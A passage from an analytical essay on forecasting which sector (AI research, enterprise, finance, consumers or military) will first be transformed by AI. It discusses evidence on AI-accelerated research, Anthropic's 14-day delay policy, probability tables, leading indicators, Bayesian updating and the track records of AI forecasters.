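Newer evidence also favours the critics on timing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each model planned the experiments for eight AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent ran them. The 24 human experts worked under the same rules, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard.

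Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time an expert and a model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

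This result matters for Epoch AI's third argument because choosing better experiments has the same effect as having more computing power. If C in the formula rises to 2.3, ten times the research effort makes progress 4.3 times faster instead of 2.4, and the upper limit on the speedup rises from about 5 times to about 12. These figures assume that the advantage carries over to a laboratory's largest experiments, but TasteVal's tasks each used a single chip.

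Several other results are less impressive. The quality of the models' final answers has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so this doesn't show that people are more original under these conditions.

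METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated pace falls to 1.4 times the earlier one when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

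### Anthropic's plan and its 14-day wait

Anthropic openly wants AI to do more of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It describes "closing the loop", a future stage at which AI could build and train its own successors, as possible but not inevitable.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable.

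In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the waits hopelessly short. If six more generations of models led to dangerous abilities, the waits would add only 84 days in total. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown.

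The 14-day wait probably won't change which use comes first. If Anthropic keeps a model for two months before releasing it, its researchers can still use it for about six weeks before any customer can. Other sectors would get it first only if Anthropic released it within those 14 days.

Epoch AI could therefore be right that ordinary work will produce most of the economic gain but wrong about the timing, because AI research may speed up first. The order of the other sectors would still matter if the gains from ordinary work came long enough afterwards for people to change their laws, jobs and institutions.

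### When an order is still informative

Long adoption lags help a forecaster put the sectors in order only if the lags differ by more than the forecaster's likely error. Suppose the errors in the forecaster's estimates of each sector's lag are independent and have a standard deviation of two years. If the expected gap between two sectors is one year, the forecaster has about a 64% chance of putting them in the right order. If the gap is four years, the chance is about 92%.

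AI could also shorten the lags. If it made half of the work of adoption ten times faster in every sector, as in the earlier example, each lag would fall by 45%. The order would stay the same, but a one-year lead would shrink to less than seven months. A lead that short might matter a lot in trading or war, but hardly matter for how firms train their staff.

Restricted access can create a gap between sectors even where adoption is easy. OpenAI initially limited the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that both companies are also restricting access to their cryptographic research. But if open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, as Breeden suggests, a lead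 that depends on access alone won't last long. It would last longer if the restricted model could improve itself, or if its users also had far more computing power.

Different laws can make the gaps between sectors last much longer. A firm may let an agent rewrite its software right away, while a financial regulator could require years of testing before an agent trades freely. These gaps vary by country, so business might get transformative AI before finance in Britain, but at the same time as finance in a country with looser rules. An emergency can also end a legal delay suddenly, especially for the military.

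In peacetime, slow purchasing, closed networks and the laws of war set the military apart from the other sectors, so there is fairly good reason to rank it last, at least for broad use. Enterprise, consumers and finance mostly use the same public models, and their readiness scores are within two points of each other. Finance's tighter rules are a reason to expect some delay there, but the evidence doesn't support a confident ranking of these three.

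## Write the forecast and revise it

A forecaster who can't confidently rank the sectors can still give each one a probability, then change it as evidence arrives.

### Six probabilities under one finishing line

The forecast needs a finishing line that works for the four sectors and for AI research, which counts separately from enterprise here. Outcomes differ too much between these five areas for a single statistic, but a panel could judge them all:

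> By December 31, 2035, most members of an expert panel chosen in advance will agree that AI has changed results in one area so much that going back would be impractical, and they will agree on this at least six months before they do for any other area.

This is narrow transformation, a much lower bar than another industrial revolution. If no area meets that bar in time, or the leader is less than six months ahead, the result is "no clear first".

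Questions about what a panel will decide are easy to misread. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will vote yes should put the chance of a majority at zero, not 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an early report on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) because of an error of this kind, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

Suppose the five areas have the same expected date for reaching the threshold, but each actual date varies independently with a standard deviation of two years. The leader would then be at least six months ahead about 73% of the time, which leaves 27% for "no clear first". AI research seems to have a head start, which makes a tie less likely, but AI that speeds up its own adoption would bring the dates closer together, so 25% is a reasonable compromise. Dividing the other 75% equally gives each area 15%, which the forecaster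 can adjust.

| Result | Start | Final | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 15% | 25% | Progress at Anthropic has already sped up, and AI seems to be the main cause. |
| Enterprise | 15% | 20% | It has the most spending and the highest readiness score, but little measured effect on productivity. |
| Finance | 15% | 15% | Better predictions pay quickly, but regulation is tight. |
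| Consumers | 15% | 8% | Many people ask AI for advice, but few let it act for them. |
| Military | 15% | 7% | Buying and testing are slow in peacetime. |
| No clear first | 25% | 25% | |

The adjustments are judgements, and the military figure is the easiest to dispute. The count of four earlier technologies gave the military 37.5%, so a forecaster who gives that history more weight, or expects a major war, should set the military's probability well above 7%.

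### What to watch

A good indicator changes before the outcome does, is public, and is hard for its source to fake. Few indicators meet all three conditions.

| Area | Indicator | Who publishes it, and how often | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Orders that agents place without prior approval | No regular series | Brokers have the data |
| Finance | Firms whose agents have broad autonomy | Bank of England and FCA, every two years | Covers much more than trading |
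| Military | Rules that drop human approval or review | Pentagon, when it revises its directive; Congress, in the yearly defence bill | Practice can differ from the rules |
| Military | Autonomous weapons that pass realistic tests | Pentagon's testing office, yearly | Many results are secret |
| Consumers | Purchases that personal agents complete | No regular series | Retailers blur advice and buying |
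| Consumers | How people spend their time | US Bureau of Labor Statistics, yearly | Slow to show a change |
| Enterprise | Employment of young workers in exposed occupations | Researchers with ADP payroll data, irregularly | AI is not the only cause |
| Enterprise | Share of work hours in which people use generative AI | Researchers at the St. Louis Fed, irregularly | Measures use, not results |
| AI research | Length of software tasks that AI can complete | METR, after some major model releases | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
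| AI research | Speed of progress inside laboratories | METR, irregularly | Depends on the laboratories' co-operation |

The broker Robinhood shows how hard it is to measure unapproved orders. In late September 2026, it gave all of its roughly 29 million customers access to trading agents (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Customers can make an agent ask before each trade, but they don't have to. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) explains that Robinhood treats the agent's decisions as the customer's own. Robinhood presumably knows how many orders go through without approval, but the figures it gave at the launch don't include that number.

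Those figures are easy to misread. More than 150,000 customers, about 0.5% of the total, had opened accounts for agents, and The Information reports that some seem to use them mainly for research. Roberts writes that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026) describes the same number as uses of Robinhood's tools. That is about 200 uses per account per day, so most are probably requests for prices and other data.

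Regulators don't fill the gap yet. In a survey of financial authorities for the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. The board suggests that authorities learn more about how autonomous trading models are, but it offers no data series on this. In the 2024 British survey, 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. In 2026, 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy. The 2024 figure counts uses and the 2026 figure counts firms, so the match between them doesn't show that nothing changed.

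The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. It also requires senior officials to review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. If the Pentagon dropped that review, it would be an early and clear sign of change. No one seems to publish a regular count of attacks that AI carries out without human approval.

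Published figures on consumers' AI shopping measure very different things. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, attributed $262 billion of online holiday sales in 2025, about 20% of the total, to the influence of AI and agents. The State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* points out that influence only means a model helped somebody decide. Retail Brew's *2026* (2026) cites a forecast that AI-driven sales would be 1.5% of online shopping in 2026, and EMARKETER's *AI Commerce 2026* adds that shoppers still complete most of these purchases on retailers' websites. The share that agents complete must be even smaller, but no major retailer publishes it.

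Single events can be useful where there is no data series to track. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a Visa or Mastercard rule on who is liable for agents' purchases, a regulator or exchange blaming retail AI agents for an abnormal share price move, and an autonomous AI team beating human-led research with equal time and computing power. A card network has little reason to write a liability rule until it expects a fair number of disputes, so that rule would be a good early sign that transformative AI is reaching consumers.

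### Revising the forecast

Suppose a regulator reports that AI agents place a tenth of the orders on a major stock exchange without prior approval. The forecaster thinks such a report is 60% likely to appear if finance is going to be first, and 20% likely otherwise. Finance started at 15%, so its new probability is

> (0.15 × 0.6)/(0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.09/0.26 ≈ 35%

The other probabilities have to fall so that the total stays at 100%. If the report is equally likely under each of those outcomes, AI research and "no clear first" both drop from 25% to about 19%, enterprise from 20% to 15%, consumers from 8% to 6%, and the military from 7% to 5%.

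The size of the change depends on the ratio of 60% to 20%. If the report were 60% likely whether or not finance was going to be first, the forecast shouldn't change, even if the report seemed impressive.

A biased source brings the two figures closer together. Suppose a company that sells trading agents publishes the report instead, and there is a 50% chance it would have done so whatever the facts were. Otherwise, it is as likely to publish the report as the regulator would be. The report is then 80% likely if finance is going to be first and 60% likely if not, so the probability that finance is first rises only to 19%.

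The company's silence would be more informative, because a company that wants to publish good news probably has none if it doesn't publish. If no report appears by the expected date, the probability for finance falls to about 8%, the same as if the regulator had stayed silent.

Forecasters can also mistakenly count the same evidence more than once. Ten news articles about the regulator's report are still one piece of evidence. A forecaster who treated just two of them as independent reports would raise the forecast for finance to 61%.

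### Judging somebody else's forecast

Five checks catch many of the weak forecasts about which sector comes first.

- Does it have a threshold? "AI will take over trading" could be true already or still be false in 2050.
- Does it mistake spending for effect? A large military budget request or a new data centre shows what somebody hopes to get from AI.
- Does it rely on one vivid incident? An amateur who builds a trading platform in six days shows that this is possible, but not that it is common or profitable.
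- Does the author sell to the sector? The forecast may still be right, but it deserves a smaller update, as in the example above.
- Would the consequences follow in any order? AI could concentrate wealth whether finance, enterprise or AI research went first, so a warning about inequality is no evidence for any of them.

In 2025, the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, predicted that within about a year a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from agentic checkout, meaning purchases completed by an AI agent. It also predicted that spending on advertising to AI agents would reach $5 billion in the same period. Enough time has now passed to check both predictions.

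The forecast has clear thresholds, although "major retailer" is vague and no public source tracks the advertising. The sales half measures effect rather than spending because it counts only completed purchases, but the advertising half measures only spending.

The report may have given too much weight to one recent event. OpenAI had just launched a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, but according to Activant Capital, it closed the checkout within six months and went back to sending shoppers to retailers' websites. The report's main author, Nathan Benaich, also runs a firm that invests in AI companies, which is a reason for some caution. The report stresses one consequence, that whoever owns the agent will control demand, but this could happen whether consumers changed first or last.

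In 2026 the State of AI Report graded the forecast a miss because there was no evidence that either threshold had been reached. The closest figure it mentioned was about $1 billion in yearly transactions, which the founder of the agent start-up Instinct reported. The grade is fair even though a retailer could have passed 5% without announcing it, because the forecast required an announcement.

Requiring two events also made the forecast much less likely to come true. If each had a 30% chance and they were independent, the chance of both would be only 9%. The State of AI Report gave no probability, so one miss is weak evidence about the quality of its forecasting.

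### How accurate have forecasts been?

The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own forecasts over its full record, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a 48% hit rate, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Many of the forecasts concern unusual events, so 48% isn't necessarily poor. The misses were more often wrong about timing than direction, which is a serious problem for anyone forecasting the order in which sectors will get transformative AI.

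Forecasters have often underestimated what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including some superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field had given them 24.6%. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including ones on climate and weapons, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts but didn't beat the trend rule. A forecaster should therefore start with the trend and ask several people for their estimates.

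Revenue forecasts were too low as well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, which explains only part of the error. Their benchmark forecasts were much more accurate, but they overestimated by a factor of about three how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

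Forecasts about people handing tasks to agents have instead been too optimistic. Like the shopping forecast, a prediction that AI agents would have more than 100 million users in 2025 failed, according to Search Engine Journal's *Scoring My 2025 Predictions*. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible because a laboratory can improve a model by itself, while an agent that shops also needs willing customers, retailers and payment companies.

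It may be easier to predict where AI spreads than when. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) found that estimates of how exposed a country's work is to AI predicted how many people there used it. A country that scored 0.10 higher on the paper's exposure scale had about 203 more users per 1,000 working-age people. This gives some support to readiness estimates, but exposure may not be the cause, because richer countries also tend to have more office work and better internet access.

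The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its expert panel repeatedly, so its results can show the same people changing their minds. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026. The median expert expected that by the end of the year, the best model would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. The best measured result was 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the progress expected by the end of the year appeared in the data in less than three weeks.

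The same panel's median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, expected this to happen in 2050. The short-term forecast was too slow, but that doesn't justify moving the 2050 date earlier by any precise amount, because the 2022 tournament found no consistent link between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

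Forecasts of faster progress can be wrong too. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario describes a very rapid path to superintelligence. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project estimates that progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The project is assessing its own work, but the error is fairly small for such a bold forecast.

Much less is known about the accuracy of economic forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 560 people: 401 from the general public, 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, and 38 forecasters with very good records. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but American economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in standard medium-term forecasts. According to *Share of US work hours assisted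 by AI in 2027?*, the panel also expects people to use generative AI in 8% of American work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030, up from 4% in 2025. The 2027 figure will be an early test of whether experts can forecast AI's spread through business better than they have forecast its abilities.
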